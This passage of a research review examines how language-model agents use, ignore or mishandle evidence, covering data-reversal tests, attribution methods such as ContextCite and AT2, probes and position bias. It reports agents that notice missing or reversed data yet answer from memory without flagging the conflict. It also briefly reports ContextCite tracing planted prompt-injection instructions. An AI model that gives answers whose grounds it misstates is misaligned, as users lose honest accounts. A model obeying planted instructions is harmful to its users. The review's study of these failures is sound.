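These names describe patterns of behavior, and the reasoning behind them may differ. The eliminated route is the most debatable. Deleting PECAM1 removes the evidence for the right answer but leaves the measurements for the other three genes. An agent that checks those genes, finds that none fits and picks the fourth option has used the data sensibly, but it gets no credit under EGA unless it also flags the missing PECAM1 data.

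### High accuracy with little dependence on the data

Across 18 questions, the three Claude models had an accuracy of 95% with the data and 83% without it, but their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. Two GPT models had similar results.

| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Follows reversed data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
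| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

Random variation between runs does not explain these results. When the edits left the evidence intact, the Claude models gave the same answer 98% of the time, as often as when they ran twice on the original data.

The figures also show that a no-evidence baseline can understate how much answers depend on the data. Subtracting 83% from 95% suggests that the data contributed only 12 percentage points, but 41% of the runs were correct and responded to both changes. Some answers that the models could have given from memory must therefore have depended on the data when they had it. In support of this, the Claude models followed reversed data in 62% of the runs where they could answer without data, and in 57% of the others.

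However, prior knowledge does seem to compete with the data. Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in the text and files of ten of the questions with meaningless codes. For the Claude models, accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, while accuracy with data barely changed (94% and 91%). The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%, and evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39% to 69%. So the agents could usually analyze the reversed data correctly, but often did not base their answers on the result when they recognized the genes.

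It is less clear that the agents were wrong to resist the reversed evidence. In one question, the researchers moved the activity of the gene RHO from the rod cells of the eye to the cone cells. Sonnet found the gene most active in cones, judged that the column looked "mis-annotated" and answered "rods" from its knowledge of biology. A biologist might do the same, since RHO carries the instructions for the light-sensitive pigment in rods. When codes replace the names, an agent has no such reason to doubt the data. Still, in most runs where the agent kept the original answer, it never mentioned a conflict, and agents followed biologically unremarkable reversals only slightly more often (67%) than reversals overall (61%).

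The agents had little prior knowledge to rely on in four synthetic genetics problems from the GeneBench-Pro benchmark. One problem asked for the difference in the strength of a contact between two stretches of DNA between patients and a comparison group. Opus estimated 1.87, but the true value was 2.40. When the researchers swapped the two groups, the true value became −2.40 and Opus estimated −1.87. The estimate was wrong both times, but it reversed exactly as the data did. This is a clear example of mishandled evidence, which ordinary scoring would have marked zero, the same as an answer that ignored the data.

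All these figures come from 18 questions. BAISBench has 193 questions in this category, but Zhang and Li found only 22 that a single calculation on the supplied data could decide, and they excluded four of those because the data did not support the official answer. They built and checked every altered version by hand. Each model answered each question three times, and with so few questions, the share of runs in which Opus followed reversed data could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 80%. Haiku had the lowest accuracy and the highest evidence-grounded accuracy, but this apparent reversal in the models' ranking is not statistically significant. The gap between accuracy and dependence on the data is much better supported because it appears in every model.

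### Noticing a change without acting on it

Agents often noticed that something was missing but still gave the same answer. After PECAM1 was deleted, Opus observed that the gene was not in the dataset's list, then chose it anyway as "the only option left". Zhang and Li call this noticing without acting. When they withdrew the evidence, the Claude models stated in 35% of runs that the question could not be answered from the data, but still gave the original answer in 84% of those runs.

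The answer format partly explains this result, because the agents had to choose one of the options. When Zhang and Li added an option saying that the data were insufficient, the Claude models chose it in 57% of the runs with withdrawn evidence and never with intact data. Their credit for giving the original answer after the evidence was withdrawn fell from 77% to 31%. Sonnet, for example, had reported that a deleted gene was absent and then answered from prior knowledge. With the same data and the extra option, it abstained. OpenAI reported a similar effect of strict output requirements.

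The extra option had much less effect when the evidence was reversed. Agents chose it in only 6% of runs, which is reasonable because the reversed data do support an answer. Credit for the original answer fell only from 30% to 21%.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found a related gap in agents that move around a simulated grid. The researchers could often read the relevant information from a model's internal states even when the model made a poor move. Changes in the accuracy of the model's stated beliefs explained only a small fraction of the changes in its actions.

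When an agent notices evidence but does not act on it, it may have either ignored or mishandled that evidence, and the chosen option is the same in both cases. If the absence of PECAM1 had no effect on the answer, the agent ignored it, even though the trace mentions it. If the agent considered the absence and wrongly decided that it did not matter, it mishandled the evidence.

Changing the evidence can affect a model's confidence without changing its answer. The Claude models' average stated confidence was 90 out of 100 on intact data, 69 after withdrawal and 77 after reversal. In some of the runs that kept their original answer, the change may therefore have had an effect, but one too weak to alter the answer. Evidence-grounded accuracy would miss this effect, just as comparing printed replies would miss the effect of the misread clause 21. For this reason, methods that remove passages one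 at a time often measure the probability of the answer.

### Why shares of blame depend on the order of repair

Another way to find the cause of errors is to repair one part of a system and see how many answers improve. This works well when each error has a single cause, but when an answer needs two repairs, the share of errors attributed to each part depends on which part is repaired first.

In a hypothetical example, a system answers 40 of 100 questions correctly. Supplying all the missing evidence raises the score to 60, and repairing the reasoning instead raises it to 55. Doing both raises it to 95.

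| First repair | Gain from evidence | Gain from reasoning | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 20 (from 40 to 60) | 35 (from 60 to 95) | 95 |
| Reasoning | 40 (from 55 to 95) | 15 (from 40 to 55) | 95 |

Missing evidence accounts for 20 points if we repair it first and 40 if we repair it second. Both figures are correct. If neither repair spoils an answer that was already right, at least 20 of the questions need both repairs, and we credit them to whichever repair we make second. The tenant's question would be one of these if the search missed clause 21 and the model would have misread the clause even if the search had found it. Fixing only one of these problems would leave her with the wrong answer.

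A similar problem affects real systems. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, gave a search agent a running checklist of the parts of a question it had not yet answered, and left the search engine and documents unchanged. Over 1,000 questions, the wrong answers they attributed to missing evidence fell from 382 to 234, but the total fell only from 551 to 533. Reasoning errors rose from 9% to 26% of the wrong answers, and abstentions from 7% to 13%.

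Part of that shift comes from how the errors were labeled. If the agent with the checklist marked a part as answered while a necessary passage was still missing, Wei and colleagues counted a reasoning error. The agent without a checklist made no such marks, so the same mistake usually counted as missing evidence. The small improvement in the total is the more reliable figure, and it suggests that finding more of the evidence was not enough to correct most of these answers.

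Repairs can also make individual answers worse. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) studied an older system that captioned images in three stages. It listed the objects and activities it detected, wrote possible captions from the list, and picked the best one. The researchers paid people to correct the output of each stage and then to rate the captions. Before any corrections, 57.8% of the captions were satisfactory. Correcting only the first stage raised this to 68.0%, only the second to 59.3%, and only the third to 73.6%. Correcting all three raised it to 86.9%.

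The order of repair can matter for individual captions, even though the separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 points from correcting everything. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the first stage wrongly listed a computer. Once people had corrected the list, the caption got worse, because the second stage treated a bear in glasses as unlikely and wrote about a person instead. The totals are probably close because effects in opposite directions cancel out across captions.

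One common solution is to average each factor's contribution over every possible order, which gives its Shapley value. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) applies this to financial forecasts, where an analyst who replaces old inputs one by one gets different attributions depending on the order. In the constructed example, the averages are (20 + 40)/2 = 30 points for evidence and (15 + 35)/2 = 25 for reasoning, which add up to the full gain of 55.

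*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses the same average to divide responsibility among the steps of an agent's work. It covers the opposite kind of interaction, in which a failure occurs only if two steps both go wrong. Correcting either step while the other stays wrong prevents the failure, so each looks fully responsible, and their shares add up to about twice the real effect. If the agent instead redoes the other step and gets it right, neither seems to matter. In a simulated failure of this kind, Shah's method assigned the two steps 0.44 and 0.45, close to an equal split of the true total of 0.91.

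An average of this kind divides the total fairly, but it does not predict how much a particular repair will gain. In the constructed example, the Shapley value assigns 30 points to evidence, but a team that fixes only the search should expect to gain 20, and a team that fixes the search after repairing the reasoning should expect to gain 40.

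## Tracing which passages influenced an answer

Reversing a whole dataset can show that an answer depended on the evidence, but a developer with one wrong answer usually needs to know which sentence led to it. Context attribution methods score each part of the context by how much it contributed to a given answer. Many use ablation, which means deleting part of the context and measuring how the probability of the answer changes. Others examine the model's attention weights or the values it computes for each token. These often take less computation, but their results are easier to misinterpret.

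### How ContextCite works

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced an attribution method of the same name. The method starts with a question, a context and an answer the model has already given, and has five steps.

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Toss a fair coin for each source to decide whether to keep it or delete it.
3. Compute the probability that the model would give the original answer from this shortened context.
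4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new coin tosses, for example 32 times.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the probability from the sources kept, and read its weights as the sources' scores.

In step 3, the language model assigns a probability to each token of the old answer rather than writing a new one. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer.

The linear model predicts log-odds, because a probability must stay between 0 and 1 while a sum of weights can take any value:

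$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + w_1v_1 + w_2v_2 + \dots + w_dv_d$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the original answer, $v_i$ is 1 if source $i$ stayed in the context and 0 if not, $w_i$ is that source's score, and $b$ is a constant. ContextCite fits the scores with LASSO, which penalizes large scores and sets many to exactly zero. This suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 shortened contexts were enough for a text of 98 sentences, whereas an ordinary linear fit would have needed at least 99. In theory, the number of shortened contexts needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

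A developer can also attribute a single statement within a longer answer. The model then scores that statement given the words before it, so the method can miss a source whose information already appears earlier in the answer. Suppose an answer gives a man's year of birth and then his age. The age follows from the year, so deleting the source of the birth date barely changes the age's score, and the age may seem to have no source.

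### A worked example with a repeated fact

Suppose the tenant's context has three sentences: clause 4, a cover-page summary that repeats the three-month rule, and a sentence about when the rent is due. The assistant answers, "You must give three months' notice." In this invented example, the probability of this answer is 0.95 if the context states the rule at least once and 0.05 if it does not, with or without the rent sentence.

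The simplest ablation method, leave-one-out, deletes one sentence at a time. If we delete either clause 4 or the summary, the other remains and the probability stays at 0.95. Both sentences score zero, like the rent sentence, so the lease seems to have had no influence on the answer.

ContextCite avoids this because some of its random subsets omit both statements of the rule. If we fit the linear model without the penalty to all eight possible subsets, clause 4 and the summary each score 2.94 and the rent sentence scores 0.

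| Statements of the rule in the context | Probability of the answer | Actual log-odds | Log-odds from the linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause 4 and the summary | 0.95 | 2.94 | 4.42 |
| Clause 4 only | 0.95 | 2.94 | 1.47 |
| The summary only | 0.95 | 2.94 | 1.47 |
| Neither | 0.05 | −2.94 | −1.47 |

The two scores add up to 5.89, which is how far the log-odds fall when both statements are deleted. But the linear model also implies that deleting clause 4 alone would lower the log-odds by 2.94, when it would change nothing. No choice of weights can fix this, because a sum cannot represent a case where either statement alone is enough.

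The problem gets worse with more copies. If five sentences stated the rule, each would score only about 0.37, because the coin tosses delete the other four only one time in 16. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspected that their method might fail when many sources contain the same information. They suggested keeping a few shortened contexts out of the fit and checking the linear model's predictions on them.

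It also helps to test what a passage can do on its own. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, measure both effects for a set of cited sentences $E$ in a context $C$:

$$\text{necessity} = \log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)$$

Here $r$ is the statement, and $C \setminus E$ is the context without the cited sentences. Clause 4 and the rent sentence both have a necessity of 0. Clause 4 preserves the answer by itself, so its sufficiency is also 0. The rent sentence does not, and its sufficiency is −2.94.

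Real contexts show the same pattern. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, gave models six related passages for each question. When Qwen3-32B received only the passage that ContextCite ranked first, it achieved 57% of the accuracy gain it got from the full context. Deleting that passage from the full context lost only 7% of the gain, presumably because the other five passages contained much of the same information.

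### Tests, cost and side effects

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three sets of questions and news summaries. One test deletes the highest-scoring sentences and measures how far the answer's log-probability falls. The other computes the linear datamodeling score, which is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random deletions, where 1 is a perfect match. On both tests, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights and two other methods.

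Newer results are less one-sided. Trinh and colleagues compared four methods on three models and the same three datasets. ContextCite had the highest linear datamodeling score every time, between 0.77 and 0.97. But on Qwen3-8B, a method called AttriBoT was much better at finding the single most important passage. On one set of questions, deleting its first choice lowered the log-probability by about 100, compared with 62 for ContextCite's. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out, which is almost what this test measures. Both tests use deletion to judge methods built on deletion, so good results are only weak evidence that deletion is the right way to measure influence.

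A ContextCite analysis with 32 runs takes about 32 times as much compute as generating the answer. The runs can be done in parallel, and once they are finished, analyzing further statements from the same answer takes very little more. This is practical for investigating a complaint, but it is a lot of compute to use on every chatbot reply.

Deletion can also change the meaning of what remains. If a text introduces John, then Charlie, and then says that "he" visits San Francisco, deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John. In the lease, deleting clause 4 leaves clause 21 as an exception to a clause that no longer exists.

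ContextCite is good at finding malicious instructions hidden in a document. In 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, it ranked the planted text first 90 times. In two much smaller sets of attacks on Phi-3-mini, it did so 90% and 85% of the time. In one apparent mistake, Phi-3-mini had refused to summarize an article about Tupper Lake, New York, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence from the article itself, about a protester who set himself on fire. But the model refused even without the planted text, so ContextCite had probably found the real cause.

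### Influence is different from support

A high score means that a sentence made the answer more likely, whether or not the sentence justifies it. In the earlier case, the misread clause 21 raised the probability of the wrong answer "no" from 0.90 to 0.97. Leave-one-out would therefore give the clause a score of about 1.3 in log-odds, although it contradicts the answer. A search for passages that support the answer would return clause 4 and miss clause 21.

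Cohen-Wang and colleagues call scores that measure a passage's influence on an answer "contributive" and citations to passages that support the answer "corroborative". Someone investigating a wrong answer needs both, because the same influence score can mean different things.

| Sentence's score | What the sentence says about the answer | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Supports it | The model used the sentence as intended, and the sentence itself may be wrong or incomplete |
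| High | Contradicts it or has no bearing on it | The model misread the sentence or gave it too much weight |
| Near zero | Supports it | The model already knew the fact, or another sentence repeats it |
| Near zero | Contradicts it | The model ignored the sentence |
| Negative | Contradicts it | The model took the sentence into account, but something else outweighed it |

Attribution can therefore help separate ignored evidence from mishandled evidence. However, it does not show whether the model used an influential sentence properly. Somebody has to check that by comparing the sentence with the answer.

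A model can do some of this checking. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B only the sentences that had most influenced its own answer and asked whether the answer followed from them. Its replies predicted which answers were correct much better than they did when it was given the entire context.

They also had the model answer again from only the highest-scoring sentences, which improved its scores on two sets of questions. Those sentences had produced the original errors, so keeping only them should not help if the model had relied on the wrong sentences, but it could help if the model had relied on the right ones and misread them because of distracting text. The improvement suggests that the model made some errors by mishandling evidence rather than ignoring it. A single corrected answer would be weaker evidence, because any change to the context can alter a reply.

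Sentences that influence a statement often also support it. Chuang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether citations supported the statements they followed. Citations chosen with ContextCite scored 64.3 out of 100 with 32 runs and 68.9 with 256. The researchers then took a model trained to write citations and trained it further to prefer sentences with high necessity and sufficiency. Its score rose from 73.8 to 77.9 without human labels. However, this reward favors any influential sentence, so citing a misread clause could be rewarded as much as citing a correctly read one.

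### Why raw attention weights are unreliable, and how AT2 uses them

Attention weights can be a shortcut for tracing influence because the model already computes them, but their reliability varies by model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues averaged the attention each sentence received across all layers and heads. The averages worked nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini. Developers adopting a new model can't know how well the averages will work without running ablations.

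The dispute over whether attention weights explain outputs is older than these models. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that attention weights correlated poorly with other measures of importance, and that they could often change the weights substantially while barely changing the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what one expects of an explanation. For tracing an error, attention weights mainly need to predict how the output changes when a passage is removed.

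Attention may not show which passages influenced an answer, partly because information can travel indirectly. In *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026), researchers told a small Qwen model that the user's dog was called Pepper and then asked for the name. They blocked attention from the answer to the word "Pepper" in five layers at a time. This had an effect only in the last five layers, where it removed 59% of the benefit of having the name in the context. The rest of the information reached the answer through attention to other tokens that had already picked it up.

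Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use ablation to learn which heads to trust. Their method, Attribution with Attention (AT2), gives source $i$ the score

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\,A_{\ell h}(i)$$

Here $A_{\ell h}(i)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the source, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the weight given to that head. To learn these weights, the researchers ran 32 random ablations on each of 2,000 examples and adjusted the weights until the scores predicted the ablations' effects. This takes about 64,000 runs, as many as ContextCite uses for 2,000 answers at 32 runs each. After that, the method needs no more ablations for that model.

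In one example, a model had to find the shortest field goal in a football report. The head with the largest coefficient attended mostly to words clearly relevant to the answer, while average attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary word.

In tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-Mini, AT2 consistently beat average attention and performed about as well as fitting a separate linear model to many ablations of each answer. This held even for Phi-3.5-Mini, where average attention again did badly. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. Scoring an answer took less than half the time of one run of the model. On HotpotQA, keeping only the passages that AT2 scored highest improved the answers more than keeping those chosen with 32 ablations.

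These results show that attention weights can be a good guide to influence once they are calibrated for a particular model. But AT2 learns to predict the effects of ablation, so it probably has the same weaknesses as ablation when facts are repeated.

Some heads may also help explain why a model ignores evidence. *HeadMem* (2026) studies "retrieval heads", which look up text in the context. When a word from the question also occurred in the context, these heads in a Llama model gave 8.99% of that word's attention to the text right after the match, compared with 0.38% for other heads. The model's answers relied on these heads, but the heads missed evidence that shared no words with the question. The model could still combine separate pieces of evidence if it received them directly. A model answering a tenant's question about notice could therefore miss clause 21, because clause 4 contains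 the word "notice" and clause 21 does not.

### When the model already knows what the passage says

Ablation removes a passage from the context but leaves any copy of the same fact in the model's weights. Trinh and colleagues tested how this overlap affects attribution. They trained three models further on a collection of cybersecurity documents and compared them with the originals. Each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions came with six passages, three from the training collection and three from a collection not used in this training.

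The first test compared how each method ranked the passages before and after the training. Agreement between the two rankings was measured from 0 to 1, with most weight on the top of the list. It was between 0.34 and 0.56 for the four methods. Two random orderings of six passages would average roughly 0.3, so the lowest results are close to chance. Some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between runs. But the three methods that use the probability of the answer, including ContextCite, also tended to give the passages lower scores once the models had learned the material, as expected.

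The second test used the scores to guess whether each passage came from the training collection. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The test included only questions that the trained model could already answer without any passages, which may explain the low accuracy. Deleting an unseen passage might have had as little effect as deleting a familiar one.

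Whether the methods failed depends on what a score should measure. Trinh and colleagues argue that a passage that supports the answer should keep its score even after the model has learned the same fact. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had defined influence as the effect of removing a passage. By that definition a low score is correct, because the model can now give the same answer without the passage. The removal definition seems more useful for diagnosing errors, as long as nobody takes a low score to mean that the passage is irrelevant.

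That misreading can do harm. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a software manual that correctly lists a command as working in one version of a programming library. If a model has already learned this, removing the passage will hardly change its answer. A system that discards low-scoring text would then discard the passage a user needs to check the answer.

### Reading the location of evidence from internal states

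At each layer, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property from these numbers. *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used probes to predict the location of the evidence.

The researchers gave small Llama, Mistral and Gemma models two tasks. In one, the context held 100 pairs of random identifiers, and the model had to return the partner of a given identifier. In the other, it held 30 documents, one of which contained the answer to a question. The researchers took the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ of the last token of the input and trained a separate probe for each layer:

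$$P(\text{evidence is at location } k) = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{w}_k\cdot\mathbf{h}+b_k)}{\sum_j \exp(\mathbf{w}_j\cdot\mathbf{h}+b_j)}$$

Training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}_k$ and constants $b_k$. The test examples contained identifiers and documents that the probes had not seen in training.

In the identifier task, the best layer's probe almost always found the right pair, even when the model returned the wrong partner or answered that there was none. In the document task, the best probe was also right more often than the model. Lu and colleagues call this pattern "know but don't tell". They also found that the model's answers tended to be less accurate when the probe did best at a later layer.

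The comparison is not entirely even, because the probe only has to pick one of 100 locations, while the model has to copy a long random identifier without a mistake. Some of the wrong answers may therefore be copying errors, though that explanation works less well for the documents, where the answers are ordinary text. The study also did not change the hidden states, so it could not show whether the model used the location that the probe found.

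### Why readable information may go unused

A probe is trained separately from the model and can use any pattern that correlates with the right label, including patterns that don't affect the model's later steps. It can also score well by memorizing individual words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes two checks for these problems. Researchers can train a second probe on random labels to see how much it can memorize, or they can remove the information the probe reads and see whether the model's behavior changes.

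*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), for example, studies a vision model that counts objects. In the final layers, probes could read the count from the model's internal values for parts of the image that contained objects, and even from those for the background. Replacing these values hardly changed the model's answer. The model had apparently already gathered the count in another place, which by then had the main influence on the answer.

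Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested a probe that predicts whether a statement is true from the hidden states of the model Gemma-2-9B. They split the hidden states into many separate features and switched off groups of them. Switching off features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of the model's outputs. Switching off an equally large group that mattered only to the probe changed 6% of outputs and mainly affected the probe's readings. Switching off a random group changed 1%.

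An intervention may also have no effect because the probe found the wrong direction, even though the model does use the information. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) shows that the most basic linear probe tends to pick directions in which the hidden states vary little. The probe reads the property well, but changing the hidden state along its direction does nothing. When the researchers penalized large values in the probe's weights and chose the size of the penalty by testing its effect on the model, they found directions that did change the behavior of Llama-2-7B.

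The choice of layer also matters. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, asked a Qwen model which continent a country is in. They could read the country from early layers, but changing this information began to affect the knowledge the model later recalled only at a later layer. The recalled facts came from the model's weights, not the context, and a related test on Llama found no sustained effect of this kind.

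Hidden states can help detect wrong answers, but *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) finds that they add only a modest benefit to signals from the output. The paper scores detectors on how well they rank wrong answers above right ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On multiple-choice questions, adding hidden states to the output signals raised the score by 0.03 for one model and 0.06 for another. On a second task, where the output signals alone already worked very well, the gain was less than 0.005.

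Researchers can also test how a model uses evidence by blocking the path between the evidence and the answer. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) does this with multiple-choice questions in which the context comes before the options. It stops the options from attending to the context and leaves all other attention in place. Average accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5%, with similar drops in three families of models. This is close to creating ignored evidence on purpose, because the evidence stayed in the context and other parts of the input could still draw on it, but much of its benefit was lost.

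The opposite experiment increases the attention on a passage to see whether the model could have used it. The review *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends repeating such experiments with a passage that is wrong. If the model follows the wrong passage just as readily, the extra attention has increased the passage's influence without improving the model's judgment.

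## How the position and length of the input affect the use of evidence

Even when a model has every passage it needs, its answer can depend on where those passages are and how much other text surrounds them. Moving clause 21 to another page, or adding a hundred pages of building regulations to the lease, does not change the tenant's rights. If either change alters the answer, the model is responding to the position of the clause or the length of the input.

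### Lost in the middle

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. Only one passage contained the answer. The others were the most relevant passages a search engine found that did not contain it. The question always came last, and the researchers moved only the passage with the answer. The table shows accuracy with 20 passages.

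| Model | No passages | Answer in 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Only the right passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1% | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% | 88.3% |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3% | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 76.1% |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0% | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 83.4% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5% | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% | 81.9% |

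GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy was higher when the answer was near the start or end of the input than when it was in the middle, where accuracy fell below the score with no passages. Its recovered share (the fraction of the evidence's possible benefit that it obtained) dropped from 0.61 with the answer in the first passage to −0.07 with the answer in the tenth. A model that ignored every passage should have matched its no-passage score, so the other passages may have misled GPT-3.5-Turbo. The instruction to use only the search results may also have lowered accuracy by discouraging answers from memory.

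The U-shape was much shallower for Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct. Their accuracy varied by between four and five points with the position of the answer, but adding the 19 extra passages lowered it by at least 16 points even when the answer was in the best position.

Liu and colleagues also tried a simpler task, in which a model had to return the value paired with a given identifier. With 300 pairs, the accuracy of one version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% when the requested pair was in the worst position. Placing the request both before and after the pairs raised its accuracy to 100%. These models process each token using only the tokens before it, so a request at the start can affect how they process the pairs. The same change made little difference to accuracy on the Wikipedia questions, which suggests that locating the passage was only part of the difficulty there.

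The U-shape did not hold everywhere. *HELMET* (2024) tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best with evidence near the end of the input. In long inputs, they often did better with evidence in the middle than at the start.

### Smaller gaps in current models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the 20-passage design with eight newer models and 500 questions in each of four languages. They measured the gap between a model's best and worst positions, which had been 22 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023. In English, the gap was 6.8 points for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, and 2.1 to 2.7 points for the four largest, which include DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.2. The gap was often larger in other languages. In Arabic, for example, it was 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4, though 1.2 for GPT-5.2.

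Most of the models still did slightly better with the answer at the beginning or end. However, chance alone would produce a small gap between the best and worst of five scores, because that gap can never be negative.

The new test is also easier in one respect, because Li and colleagues chose the other 19 passages at random, whereas the 2023 study chose passages that resembled the right one. When the 2023 researchers tried random passages, accuracy rose but still depended on position, so the easier passages probably don't explain the whole improvement. Twenty passages are also a short input by current standards (about 3,000 tokens in the 2023 study), and gaps that are small in this test could be larger in a document of several hundred pages.

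Accuracy varied less when the DeepSeek models reasoned at length before answering. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which this reasoning helped DeepSeek-V3.2. Without it, the model had mishandled evidence in 38.4% of them by failing to reconcile conflicting passages. In 27.7%, it had cited some passages but left out the most relevant one, which it may have ignored. The researchers found no clear explanation for the rest.

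### When the question itself is in the middle

In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects in some recent models, but they moved the entire task. They placed each school math problem, facts and question together, either in the middle or at the end of a long input. The filler was other math problems with solutions, math problems without solutions, or unrelated news and encyclopedia text. The table gives accuracy for the four newest models at about 64,000 tokens, with 50 problems in each condition.

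| Model | Solved problems: task at end | Solved problems: task in middle | Unsolved problems: task at end | Unsolved problems: task in middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 96% | 100% | 82% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94% | 96% | 98% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 96% | 98% | 100% | 50% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | 68% | 84% | 30% |

The researchers tested only five older models with unrelated text. For three of them, moving the task changed accuracy by at most four points at any length. One of the three, MiMo-v2-Flash, scored 98% with the task at the end of unrelated text and 100% with it in the middle. Among solved math problems, the same move lowered its score from 96% to 8%. A small Qwen model lost about 30 points even in unrelated text.

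Similar problems apparently did so much harm because the models often solved one of them instead of the task. Among the five older models, 76% of wrong answers matched the correct answer to a filler problem when the task was in the middle, compared with 22% when it was at the end. This mistake could not easily happen in the 2023 design or its repetition, because the question always came last and only the evidence moved. An assistant might make it if the tenant's question sat in the middle of a long email thread, followed by questions from other tenants. Correctly answering another tenant's question would be a failure to identify the task, and would reveal little about how the model uses evidence.

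At 8,000 tokens, adding a copy of the task at the end brought all nine models within four points of their normal accuracy with the task at the end. At 64,000 tokens, it worked fully for two of the four older models that needed it, but the other two remained 10 and 12 points short. Zhang and colleagues note that the copy makes the task more recent, more frequent and more prominent together, so its success does not show which of these changes mattered.

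### Whether the architecture causes the U-shape

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, argues that the U-shape exists before a model has learned anything. The argument depends on two features of most language models. Each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, and a residual connection carries part of each token's value directly into the next layer. In an untrained model, attention has no reason to favor any token, so it roughly averages all the available ones. In simplified form, a layer changes the value $h_i$ of token $i$ to

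$$h_i^{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,h_i + \alpha\,\frac{1}{i}\sum_{j \le i} h_j$$

where $\alpha$ is the share that comes from attention.

If we apply the rule to three tokens over two layers with $\alpha = 0.5$, the last token's final value is 32% from the first token, 24% from the second and 44% from the third. The first token has a large share because it enters every average, including those that later tokens pass on. The last has a large share because the residual connection preserves part of its own value. The second benefits less from both effects. Adding layers shifts influence toward the start of the input. Without residual connections, a token a fraction $x$ of the way through a long input has an influence proportional to $(\ln 1/x)^{H-1}$ after $H$ layers.

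Chowdhury measured the influence of input positions in an untrained Qwen model with 24 layers, and they ranked almost exactly as predicted. The most influential positions had about 100 times as much influence as the least influential ones in the untrained model, and about 1,000 times as much in the trained version.

This is good evidence of a model's bias at the start of training, but it doesn't predict how often a trained model will miss a passage. Chowdhury doesn't claim that the bias can't be overcome, or that this measure of influence is the same as retrieval accuracy. The gaps of two to three points in large models suggest that training can largely overcome the bias. Small models can sometimes overcome it too. In the 2026 study of attention weights described earlier, Liu hid a code at random depths in up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text, and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters gave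 the right code 96% to 100% of the time.

The theory also does not fully explain why models do well with the last passage. The advantage from residual connections applies only to the last token, which in these tests belongs to the question. Chowdhury finds that training spreads this advantage over the final 10% to 15% of the input, so learning accounts for part of the right-hand side of the U.

### When a model can recite the evidence but not use it

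Du and colleagues report the results that are hardest to reconcile with a clean division between gathering evidence and reasoning from it. They took short problems, split each into evidence and a question, and added filler. One task lists the values of 50 variables and asks for the sum of three. The others are school math, multiple-choice questions and programming. As in the multiple-choice test described earlier, the model copied out the evidence and the question in separate runs, and only exact copies counted.

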